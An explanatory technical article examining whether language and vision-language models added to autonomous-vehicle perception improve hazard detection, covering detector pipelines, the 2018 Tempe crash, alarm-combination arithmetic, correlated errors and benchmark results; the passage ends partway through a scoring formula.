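# Language models in vehicle perception: does added language reasoning improve hazard detection?

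## How a vehicle detects hazards and where a language model can be added

Vehicle perception is the part of an automated or assisted driving system that turns sensor data into a description of what is on the road, where it is and how it moves. Most of this work is done by detectors, specialised vision models that find objects of the classes they were trained on, such as cars and pedestrians, and give their positions. Developers have recently begun to add a language layer, which is any language model or vision-language model (VLM) that interprets, checks or supplements the perception system's output. A VLM takes images and text together and produces either text or a score for how well the two match.

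Developers hope such models will help with semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on a scene's meaning or context. For example, a ball rolling across a street does a car no harm, but a child may follow it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where turning around may be the right decision even if the lanes are physically clear. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text about balls, children, fires and their consequences, while a detector learns mostly from labelled boxes.

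### From camera frame to brakes

In the traditional design, a camera frame goes through four stages: detection, tracking, prediction and planning. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Other sensors, usually radar and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser light), supply or refine the distances. Tracking then links the boxes in this frame to those in earlier ones. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2026) defines tracking as a function that assigns each detection to a persistent identity or leaves it unmatched. Prediction uses each object's class and the past positions supplied by tracking to estimate where the object will go. Planning compares these estimates with the vehicle's intended path and changes speed or steering where they cross.

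An error early in this chain can cause a failure several stages later. The best public record of this is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test vehicle struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never became "pedestrian". The software discarded an object's tracking history every time its label changed, so each new prediction of her path ignored her earlier movement. Some predictions treated her as a stationary object and others as traffic moving along the next lane. The system did not place her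 fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Few current systems fully separate these four stages. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, while Waymo has merged many small modules into a few large ones and rejects the pure single-network approach. The four stages are still useful names for jobs that any driving system has to do.

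### Unlisted objects and misread ones

Engineers fix a detector's classes before training. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, describe most deployed detectors as closed-set in this sense, and their measurements show why an unlisted object tends to vanish. For each candidate box the detector computes a probability for every class on its list, and the confidence score is the largest of these:

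confidence = max over listed classes *c* of *p*(*c* | box)

The system treats boxes with low confidence as background. A fallen mattress doesn't closely resemble any of the listed classes, so all its probabilities are low and its score is similar to that of empty road. Zhang and colleagues compared the distributions of scores for known objects, unknown objects and background in 890 photographs, using a distance that increases as two distributions become less alike. The distance from background was 0.530 for known objects but only 0.126 for unknown objects.

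The same experiment shows that this problem can be fixed without a language model, so a fix should not automatically be credited to language. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on that combined the confidence score with the box's size and position and a signal from the detector's last hidden layer. With this add-on, the separation between unknown objects and background was 0.538. The detector had evidently picked up the unknown objects, but its confidence score did not reflect this. However, the experiment used general photographs, not road scenes.

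The usual reference for road scenes is *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 1,500 driving scenes drawn from three larger collections. It contains nearly 6,000 objects, such as dogs, strollers and traffic cones, more than 90 per cent of them from classes that common driving datasets leave out. The best standard detector reached an average recall of 12.8 per cent. That figure is old, and the sample was deliberately hard. For the largest collection, Li and colleagues removed candidate objects that an existing detector had already recognised as members of common classes. The figure indicates how detectors perform on objects they were not built to detect, but it does not estimate how often they encounter such objects in traffic.

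A vehicle can still avoid an object that its detector cannot label. Lidar and radar return echoes from a mattress with or without a label. The Uber system had a class, "other", for unidentified objects, and Zhang and colleagues note that deployed vehicles rely on redundant sensors and emergency stops when the detector cannot identify something. Comparing a VLM with a camera-only detector therefore somewhat overstates the VLM's benefit, since few driverless vehicles rely only on such a detector.

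A vehicle can also fail when its detector is right. Some Tesla drivers found their cars reacting to a stream of traffic lights that were cargo on the truck ahead, and others found their cars braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) collected these cases in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* and called them semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of observations that are each familiar on their own. The truck really was carrying traffic lights, so the detector's high confidence was justified and a better confidence score would not have helped. A longer class list would not have helped either, because common driving datasets do not separate working lights from lights a driver should ignore. Engineers can collect examples and retrain, but only after such a failure has happened. A language layer has the most obvious appeal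 for these cases because the error was in interpretation.

### How a vision-language model processes a camera image

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. It computes a probability for every possible next token in a sequence, adds one of those tokens to the sequence, and repeats. Developers enable such a model to handle pictures by converting them into lists of numbers of the same kind.

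The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design from a widely used family of open models. A vision encoder divides the image into patches 14 pixels on a side and computes a list of features for each. A small two-layer network then converts the features of each group of four neighbouring patches into a single list, called a visual token, which is the same length as the list that represents a word. The language model receives the visual tokens and the prompt's tokens in one sequence and processes both in the same way.

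The projection has to be learned. For the next model in the family, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage that updates only this connecting network and keeps the vision encoder and the language model fixed. This stage uses about 67 billion tokens, drawn largely from images with captions. The network learns to translate image features into a space that the language model already handles.

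A VLM can lose detail when it compresses an image into tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the Gemma 3 models divide an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then average these into 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. According to *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026), many hazards in COOOL, a benchmark of dashcam videos with unexpected dangers, measure less than 50 by 50 pixels when a driver begins to react, so a distant deer could fit inside the area of one token. The encoder mixes information between patches before the averaging, so token size does not strictly limit the detail a model can detect, but the compression is a plausible reason why VLMs locate objects less precisely than detectors do.

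The model's output depends on the prompt. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM five frames spanning five seconds of video and limited its answer to three tokens, in effect one word ("Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown"). Other developers ask the model to write out its reasoning about the scene before it answers, which is also called chain of thought. Each extra token requires another pass through the network. The difference matters when judging whether reasoning improves hazard detection, because a one-word answer from a language model involves no written reasoning.

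CLIP, a model from OpenAI that often appears under the same heading, works otherwise. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two separate encoders, one for images and one for text, on 400 million images with accompanying text. Each encoder outputs a vector, and the score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

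*s*(image, text) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* is the image vector and *v* the text vector. In each training batch of *N* pairs, the procedure pushed up the score of the *N* true pairs and pushed down that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. CLIP writes nothing and answers no questions; it can only score texts that somebody supplies. That is still enough for zero-shot use, meaning use on a task without training on examples of that task, since a user can type in the name of a new class and see how well an image matches it.

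Greer and colleagues turned this into a hazard alarm. They scored how well each frame matched a phrase such as "hazard on the road" and subtracted its score for "normal driving scene". They classed the frame as hazardous if the difference exceeded a threshold, which they tuned on labelled videos. Such a system does no reasoning in language, so any success is evidence only that features learned from captions are useful.

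### Where developers attach a language layer

The CLIP alarm applies to the whole scene and does not locate the hazard. A second option is to keep the detector and pass its output to a text-only language model. Elhafsi and colleagues did this in the first experiments with language models as semantic monitors. Twice a second, a detector that accepts free-text object names produced a description of the scene, and the language model checked it for anything likely to confuse the driving software. The language model did not receive the image, so it could not flag an object missing from the description.

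*VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combines a vehicle's detections with those of roadside sensors, gives a VLM a narrower task. Two detectors propose boxes, and the system generates small variations of each. The VLM then picks an adequate box, selects one correction from a fixed menu, or rejects the object. It may reject only objects that the roadside unit alone reported, so it cannot delete anything the vehicle's own detector found. Lin and colleagues state that it also cannot output an object absent from every detection list. A check of this kind can therefore remove false alarms and correct positions, but it cannot find hazards that both detectors missed.

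Most VLMs are too slow for the innermost control loop. Guo and Su (2026), in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that the loop takes 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one VLM call on typical vehicle hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. Runwal and colleagues therefore proposed a monitor that runs beside the driving system once or twice a second, processes the images directly and can trigger a fallback manoeuvre, a simple safe action such as slowing to a stop. Waymo's design is similar, but its VLM sends semantic signals to the planning model and does not take over.

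A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) puts the language model in the main processing pipeline. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a vision-language model (VLM) takes in images from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a short passage linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which the system converts into a path. The action expert uses both the written passage and the VLM's stored internal results for the images and prompt. The images can therefore affect the path without going through the passage, and experiments are needed to show whether the passage affects it too.

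Finally, developers can use a language model only during training and leave it out of the vehicle. In distillation, they train a small "student" network to reproduce what a large "teacher" computes, then install only the student. *Orion-Lite* (2026) reports that a student with no language model consistently outperformed its teacher, which contains a language model of seven billion parameters. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions changed what its cameras picked up next. The student also trained on correct driving paths, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributed to the result. The result does show that a car can drive at that level in those tests without any language processing on board.

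| Attachment | Input | Output | Authority over the vehicle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-scene hazard score | A camera frame and a few fixed phrases | One number per frame | None until another module acts on the number | Greer and colleagues |
| Check on detector output | Candidate boxes, camera crops, view of sensor points from above | Select, correct or reject | Changes the object list within set limits; cannot add objects | Lin and colleagues |
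| Text model reading a list of detections | Object names and context, as text | Text naming possible sources of confusion | Warning only | Elhafsi and colleagues |
| Slow monitor beside the driving system | Several frames and a prompt | "Normal" or "Anomaly" | Can trigger a fallback manoeuvre | Runwal and colleagues |
| Driving VLA | Camera images, own motion, prompt | Written reasoning and a path | Proposes the path the vehicle follows | *Alpamayo-R1* |
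| Teacher used only in training | Training scenes | Targets for a smaller model | None on the road | *Orion-Lite* |

Guo and Su sort driving models by how much language processing runs on the vehicle, from none to every frame. Two types fall in between. Some models reason in internal vectors without producing text, and others call their language component only on demand. One of the on-demand models calls it in about 15 per cent of scenarios.

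### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Runwal and colleagues tested their monitor on clips made for the British hazard perception test, which learner drivers take. Its judgements with the model's weights at 16-bit precision were as follows.

| | Monitor answered "Anomaly" | Monitor gave no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| No hazard | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Total | 135 | 111 | 246 |

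Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real hazards that a system flags (51 of 66, or 77 per cent). Precision is the share of its alarms that are real hazards (51 of 135, or 38 per cent). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that it flags (84 of 180, or 47 per cent), and specificity is one minus that rate. A system that always sounds the alarm has perfect recall, so recall means little without precision or the false-alarm rate.

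Precision depends on how common hazards are, and they are far more common in test sets than on roads. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, were run on 10,000 windows of video of which 100 held a hazard, it would catch 77 of them and raise 4,620 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 38 per cent to under 2. One hazard per hundred windows is still high for ordinary driving, so precision on the road would be lower still. As long as the harmless scenes are of the same kind, the false-alarm rate does not change with how common hazards are, so it carries over from a test set to the road better than precision does.

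Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of hazard detection. When Runwal and colleagues compressed the model's weights to a 4-bit format called NF4, its accuracy on these clips rose from 60 to 69 per cent even though it missed 59 of the 66 hazards. Accuracy rose because the model had mostly stopped raising alarms and most of the windows were harmless.

None of these counts includes time. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of, and a vehicle's speed and brakes determine how much it needs. The Uber system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At 44 miles per hour, stopping within those limits takes about 41 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. If a correct warning came later than that, braking alone could reduce the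 force of a collision but could not prevent it.

### Finding, judging and acting

"The model detects hazards" can mean that it finds an object, that it identifies the object as dangerous, or that the vehicle acts better as a result. In the Tempe crash, the system did the first without the other two following in time. It found the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which was ample time to stop, but did not determine that she was in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which by the arithmetic above was too late. It then waited another second because Uber, concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator had been looking down towards a phone, and the NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The audible alert came 0.2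 seconds before impact. A better detector would have changed little, but a better assessment of the danger at 2.6 seconds, when the system first labelled her a bicycle, might have left just enough room to stop.

Language models can also judge risk differently when given the same findings. Carvalho and colleagues gave three models identical records of city driving near pedestrians, with the same prompt and numerical risk scale. The models differed systematically in how severe they rated the risk and which evidence they relied on. Carvalho and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to real ambiguity in the scenes. If they are right, the single "correct" danger label needed to calculate any recall figure is partly a convention.

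Different tests support different claims. A one-word answer of "Anomaly" on a clip with a hazard counts as a hit even if the model responded to a harmless shadow in the same frame, so this kind of score does not measure finding an object separately from judging whether it is dangerous. Question-and-answer benchmarks test more of what a scene contains, but Greer and colleagues object that they test only description, not whether the vehicle brakes, yields or waits when it should. Testing that requires connecting the model's output to the controls, where false alarms have consequences that a recorded clip cannot reproduce. Uber's engineers were worried enough about those consequences to delay braking. Anyone who connected the brakes to a monitor that flags 47 per cent of harmless scenes would have to decide whether to do the same.

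## What a language layer can and cannot add in principle

We can work out some of what a language layer can do for hazard detection from its inputs and arithmetic, without running a test. Arithmetic also shows how a layer that catches many hazards can still make a detection system worse.

### Where a gain could come from

A language layer could improve hazard detection by adding knowledge learned from text, which covers objects too rare to have many labels in driving datasets, such as a ladder that has fallen off a van. The vision encoder still has to produce features that the language model can connect with ladders. Training the encoder on captioned web images can help, because they cover many more kinds of object than driving datasets do.

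A VLM also has an open vocabulary, so a user can add a class by typing its name. Someone must still think of that name or use a general term such as "hazard", and Greer and colleagues found that their general phrases produced many more false alarms than phrases naming one kind of danger.

More labels help least where the danger depends on context. With 100 kinds of object there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, most of which will never appear in a dataset. Context can also help identify an object. Runwal and colleagues give the example of a deflated ball that looks like a shadow. If nothing nearby could cast a shadow there, the dark patch is more likely to be a ball.

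The same background knowledge can mislead when an object is rare, because past experience suggests it is absent. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples of three separately trained VLMs making the same confident error, such as denying that an object was there, while making little use of the image. These examples come from a set of known failures, so they don't show how often this happens. On ordinary images, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent models detected the relevant objects in most cases, whereas older ones missed many in the harder of two image sets. However, an object counted as relevant only if a person had mentioned it when describing the image, which probably favours prominent objects over distant debris.

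### Information that never reaches the layer

Better reasoning cannot help a text-only model distinguish a road with a hazard from an empty road if it receives the same list of detections for both. If the detector misses a mattress on one road and returns the same list for an empty road, the model must give both roads the same answer, or the same probability of each answer if it picks its words at random. Its recall on missed objects therefore equals its false-alarm rate on empty roads that produce the same lists.

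The list may still contain indirect evidence of an object it omits. If three cars ahead all swerve at the same point, a language model could infer that something is in the way, though not what it is. Lin and colleagues' system could not use such evidence because it cannot add objects to the list.

A VLM that receives the image avoids this problem, but it cannot use detail lost when the image was shrunk. For example, in a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, an object half a metre across spans about 20 pixels at 41 metres, the stopping distance worked out earlier for a car at 44 miles per hour. Shrinking the image to 800 pixels wide reduces that span to about 8 pixels, less than the width of one 14-pixel patch. Greer and colleagues suggest that shrinking may explain why their alarm did poorly on road debris. Sending full-resolution crops would help, but the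 system must first locate the region to crop, and a detector that missed the object won't locate it.

### Combining two alarms

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Suppose also that the language layer performs like the monitor Runwal and colleagues measured, with a recall of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 0.47. The system can sound an alarm when either component flags a hazard, or only when both do.

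If the two components miss hazards independently, the either-fires rule misses only what both miss:

recall (either) = 1 − (0.10 × 0.23) = 0.977

recall (both) = 0.90 × 0.77 = 0.693

The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rates for harmless scenes. The either-fires rule gives no alarm only if neither component fires, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − (0.99 × 0.53), or about 0.475. If the rule requires both to fire, the rate is 0.01 × 0.47, or about 0.005.

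Unless the detector and the language layer miss hazards independently, their individual recalls only set limits on the recall of a system that flags a hazard when either one does. This combined recall is at least as high as that of the better component, and it reaches 1 if the layer catches every hazard the detector misses.

| Rule | Recall if independent | Possible recall | False-alarm rate if independent | Possible false-alarm rate |
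|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.90 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Layer alone | 0.77 | – | 0.47 | – |
| Either fires | 0.977 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.475 | 0.47 to 0.48 |
| Both must fire | 0.693 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.005 | 0 to 0.01 |

The either-fires rule lets through nearly all of the layer's false alarms, whatever the overlap. Requiring both to fire removes most of them, but the layer can then only veto detections, so recall can never rise above the detector's own 0.90. A developer who wants the layer to find missed hazards needs the either-fires rule and has to accept its false alarms, which are also a safety problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls them "ghosts" and points out that braking hard for no reason at high speed is dangerous when another car is close behind.

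That work proposes three subsystems and a majority vote. The vote misses a hazard only if at least two subsystems miss it, so if each has a miss rate of *p*, the vote's miss rate is at most 3*cp*². The factor *c* is 1 if the misses are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. With *p* = 0.10 and *c* = 1, the bound is 0.03. The vote reduces false alarms for the same reason. The proposal relies on each subsystem using a different technology, and a detector and a VLM that share a camera don't meet that condition.

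### When both models miss the same hazard

The overlap can be put into one number, the correlation ρ between the two components' misses. It is 0 if they are unrelated and rises as they coincide. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use it to work out how often redundant networks fail together. For two components with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

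P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If the detector has a miss rate of 0.10 and the language layer has one of 0.23, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.023 + 0.126ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.25, the two together have a recall of 0.945, counting a hazard as detected if either fires, and the layer catches about 45 per cent of the hazards that the detector misses. At ρ = 0.57, the combined recall is 0.905, and the layer catches only about 5 per cent of the hazards that the detector misses. The layer's own recall over all hazards is 0.77 in both cases, so it is a poor measure of what the layer adds.

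Engineers have known for decades that separately built systems can fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without consulting each other. Twenty-three versions were right on more than 99.9 per cent of a million test cases, but eight versions failed at once on some cases, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. The programmers also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that further experiments, including some sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry, replicated the result.

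Neural networks behave similarly. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured how their errors correlated. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.58 for handwritten letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for small photographs. Both sets of images still came from the same dataset, which probably kept the correlation high.

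*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between errors in the outputs of pairs of larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which gives little reason to expect that better models will make more varied mistakes.

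None of these experiments paired a road-scene detector with a VLM. The detector learns from boxes and the VLM largely from captions, so their correlation may well be lower than the 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues found. But fog, glare, darkness and distance make a hazard harder to detect for any model that uses the same camera. Measuring the language layer's recall on the hazards that the detector missed would show whether the correlation is lower.

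### What rarity does to an alarm

The earlier example, in which precision fell as hazards became rarer, follows from a general formula. If a fraction *h* of windows contains a hazard, and the system has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

If one window in 1,000 contains a hazard, then with *r* = 0.77 and *f* = 0.47, about one in 600 of the layer's alarms is correct. The next table shows the results of all four rules for 100,000 windows, 100 of which contain a hazard, assuming independence.

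| Rule | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 999 | 1 in 12 |
| Layer alone | 77 | 46,953 | 1 in 611 |
| Either fires | 98 | 47,482 | 1 in 487 |
| Both must fire | 69 | 470 | 1 in 8 |

Under the either-fires rule, the layer catches about eight more hazards and raises about 46,500 more false alarms, or roughly 6,000 for each extra hazard. If a new window arrives every two seconds, the layer sounds an alarm about once every four seconds of ordinary driving. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.47 to below 0.0008 for half of its alarms to be right.

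Whether low precision matters depends on what the alarm triggers. If only one alarm in 600 is correct, a response is worthwhile only if a needless one does less than about a six-hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents. Re-examining part of the image at full resolution could meet that condition, but emergency braking in traffic very likely could not.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

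Runwal and colleagues propose suppressing brief errors by requiring several consecutive alarms before the vehicle acts. If successive windows were independent, requiring three would cut the layer's false-alarm rate from 0.47 to 0.47³, or 0.10, and requiring five would cut it to 0.02. Recall would also fall, since a hazard visible in exactly three windows would trigger all three alarms with probability 0.77³, or 0.46. A hazard that stays in view longer gives the layer more chances to produce the required run of alarms, but the warning then comes later.

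The car also keeps moving during the wait. In Runwal and colleagues' video test, a new window began every two seconds, so a third alarm would come at least four seconds after the first. At 44 miles per hour, the car travels about 79 metres in four seconds, nearly twice the 41 metres it needs to stop.

Running the layer more often shortens the wait but makes the alarms less independent. Each window covers five seconds, so windows that start two seconds apart share three seconds of video. If they start half a second apart, they share four and a half, and the second alarm nearly repeats the first.

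False alarms in different windows can have the same cause, even when the windows share no video. A billboard that looks like a stop sign will still look like one a moment later. If a false alarm had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row would leave a false-alarm rate of 0.47 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.38, rather than the 0.10 expected if the alarms were independent.

Misses also persist from frame to frame. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a dark, distant car that a lidar detector lost for three time steps and then found again. They assumed that the tracker initially assigned a 99.9 per cent probability to the car's existence and that the detector missed such a car 5 per cent of the time. Three misses in a row would reduce that probability to 11 per cent if the misses were independent, but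 only to 87.5 per cent if misses tended to persist. A system that treats repeated frames as independent can therefore dismiss a real car as easily as it can accept a false hazard.

It is uncertain how far a vehicle must travel before its errors become independent. Gottschalk and colleagues guess that little correlation remains after 10 metres, which a car at 44 miles per hour covers in half a second. Their guess seems optimistic for a billboard visible from 100 metres away, or for traffic lights carried on a truck that the car is following.

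### What a comparison must hold fixed

In the independent case above, adding a language layer raises recall from 0.90 to 0.977. If the layer were replaced with an alarm that fires at random in 47 per cent of windows, recall with an alarm from either source would be 1 − (0.10 × 0.53), or 0.947, at the same false-alarm rate. Chance alone would therefore produce about three-fifths of the gain. Lowering the detector's own alarm threshold should do better than chance, so a fair test would lower it until the detector alone has the same false-alarm rate as the combined system, then compare recall.

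Other differences can produce a gain in the same way.

| What differs | How it could raise recall without language reasoning | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | An encoder trained on captioned images may give better features for rare objects | Attach a small classifier to the same encoder, with no language model |
| Training data | The VLM may have trained on more pictures of rare objects, or on the test scenes themselves | Train both systems on the same images and test on newly recorded scenes |
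| Model size | A larger network may make fewer errors of every kind | Compare with a vision-only model of similar size |
| Alarm threshold | More alarms catch more hazards, even at random | Compare recall at the same false-alarm rate |
| Time allowed | The VLM may get more video or more computation for each decision | Give both systems the same frames and computing time |

Changes to the input that add no information about hazards can also determine whether a VLM beats a detector. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, compared ten general-purpose VLMs with two detectors on 1,126 difficult driving frames. They shrank the images to fit within 800 by 600 pixels and drew rulers along two edges to help the VLMs state coordinates. Their main score was mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across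 classes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes. Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.695 and beat both detectors. Without the ruler marks, its score fell to 0.525, and the better detector, RT-DETRv4, beat every VLM.

Reasoning about the whole scene may have made the best VLMs more robust in poor visibility, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but the VLMs and detectors also differed in encoder, training data and size, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' VLM was better than a trained selector at choosing among candidate boxes, but it received camera crops and sensor points, while the selector received only confidence scores and geometric and source information.

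Even a comparison with every control in the table would measure only the effect of the language model as a whole. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, an experimenter has to keep the same model and images, compare answers with and without the reasoning, and give both versions the same amount of computation. Without equal computation, the extra tokens might help only by giving the network more steps to process the image.

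## Tests of language models as hazard detectors on recorded scenes

Most researchers have so far tested the language layer alone. They take scenes with known labels, ask the model whether each one is hazardous, and count the hits and false alarms. These tests cannot show how many of a detector's misses the layer would catch, but they give the layer's recall and false-alarm rate, which a developer needs as a starting point.

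### Judging a list of detected objects

The first experiments of this kind used simulated scenes. Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt the Tesla failures in CARLA, a driving simulator. On 16 routes the car passed a stop sign printed on a billboard or poster, and on 18 it met a truck carrying traffic lights. Another 15 routes had an out-of-place object, such as an elephant or a boat, in the next lane, and 20 were ordinary routes with working signs and lights. OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 checked the detector's list, reasoning step by step before it answered.

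The monitor caught 92 per cent of the 50 anomalies and raised a false alarm on 22 per cent of 1,585 harmless observations. It did worst on ordinary routes with traffic lights, where 46 per cent of observations triggered an alarm. Detector errors caused much of this. In one scene the detector labelled a real stop sign as an "image of a stop sign on a billboard", which the language model reasonably flagged. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the detector's list with a perfect description from the simulator, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8 per cent.

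The scoring method inflates the recall. The study counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any point while it was in view, but counted false alarms per observation. On the routes with anomalies, the monitor flagged 12 per cent of harmless observations. A random alarm at that rate would catch 72 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The result with perfect descriptions is harder to explain by chance. The false-alarm rate on those routes was then 5 per cent. A random alarm at that rate would catch only 40 per cent of such anomalies, but the monitor caught all of them.

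Elhafsi and colleagues also ran two conventional anomaly detectors on the same routes. One measured how far the image features were from those of normal driving. Its false-alarm rate was 21 per cent, nearly the same as the language model's, and it caught 48 per cent of the anomalies. The other measured the object detector's uncertainty and caught 30 per cent, with 7 per cent false alarms. The order reversed when the task was to notice the object detector's own mistakes. The uncertainty measure caught 80 per cent of them and flagged 46 per cent of correct outputs. The language model caught 9 per cent and flagged 42 per cent of correct outputs, which is worse than guessing. It received only the detector's list, so it had little to check that list against.

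In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to real images. They collected 12 scenes of a kind that had reportedly caused automated vehicles to fail, described each with the same open-vocabulary detector, and gave the descriptions to four text models. Each model had to output its level of confidence that the scene was anomalous. Five of the scenes show the range of answers.

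| Scene | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement showing cyclists on the back of a vehicle | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Truck carrying traffic lights | 85% | 60% | 18% | 85% |
| Stop signs printed on the back of a truck | 90% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Picture of a road on a panel across the real road | 90% | 90% | 85% | 95% |

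In six of the 12 scenes, the highest and lowest scores were at least 67 points apart, although all four models received the same description and prompt. A developer who switched from one of these models to another would therefore need to choose a new alarm threshold. Qwen's 14.28 per cent for the printed stop signs is one-seventh, and Llama's 85.71 per cent for another scene is six-sevenths, so the models may have counted items in the description instead of estimating a probability.

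The test provides less evidence of how well the models detect hazards. It included no normal scenes, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Loukas and colleagues also gave the detector a search phrase for every scene, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". The language model then only had to label such a truck as odd. On the road, nobody would know in advance which phrase to supply.

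### Scoring whole frames with CLIP

Tests on recorded video need footage of unusual hazards, which usually comes from *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), a set of 200 dashcam videos. The hazards range from kangaroos and wild boars to plastic bags and smoke, along with ordinary cars and pedestrians. More than 10,000 of the boxes that annotators drew around objects are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. In the original competition, entrants received the annotators' boxes and had to pick out the hazardous one, name the hazard, and say when the driver began to react, so the task tested their judgement of objects more than their ability to find them. Because the videos were collected for their hazards, measuring a false-alarm rate requires adding footage of ordinary driving from another source.

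*Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to detect hazards in these videos with a chain of language models. One VLM described hazards in 25 frames of each video, and a second listed the objects in the whole video. A text model then kept only what appeared in both. The researchers scored the remaining description from 0 to 1 by its similarity in meaning to a human one. The average score was 0.39, below the 0.80 they had set as the threshold for a successful detection.

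That average mixes apparently good descriptions with videos for which the system produced nothing, so it is not a recall figure. Some of the missing descriptions are probably due to the requirement that two VLMs agree, which discarded any hazard that either one missed. The system also ignored any image region less than 175 pixels wide or high. This excludes the small, distant hazards that make COOOL difficult, even though those are the ones that leave time to brake. Shriram and colleagues defend the cutoff as a way to focus on hazards that matter, citing a scrap of debris on an exit ramp that the driver was not taking.

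Greer and colleagues used the simpler CLIP alarm described earlier, which compares a frame's scores for a hazard phrase and a "normal" phrase. They wrote a pair of phrases for each of seven types of hazard and another for hazards in general, and marked when each hazard was present. They added ordinary driving footage until they had about 34,000 frames with a hazard and as many without.

Their measure is overlap in time. *P* is the time that is both hazardous and flagged, divided by the time that is either. *N* is the same ratio for harmless time and silence. The combined score is

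*G* = 1 − √{[(1 − *P*)² + (1 − *N*)²] / 2}

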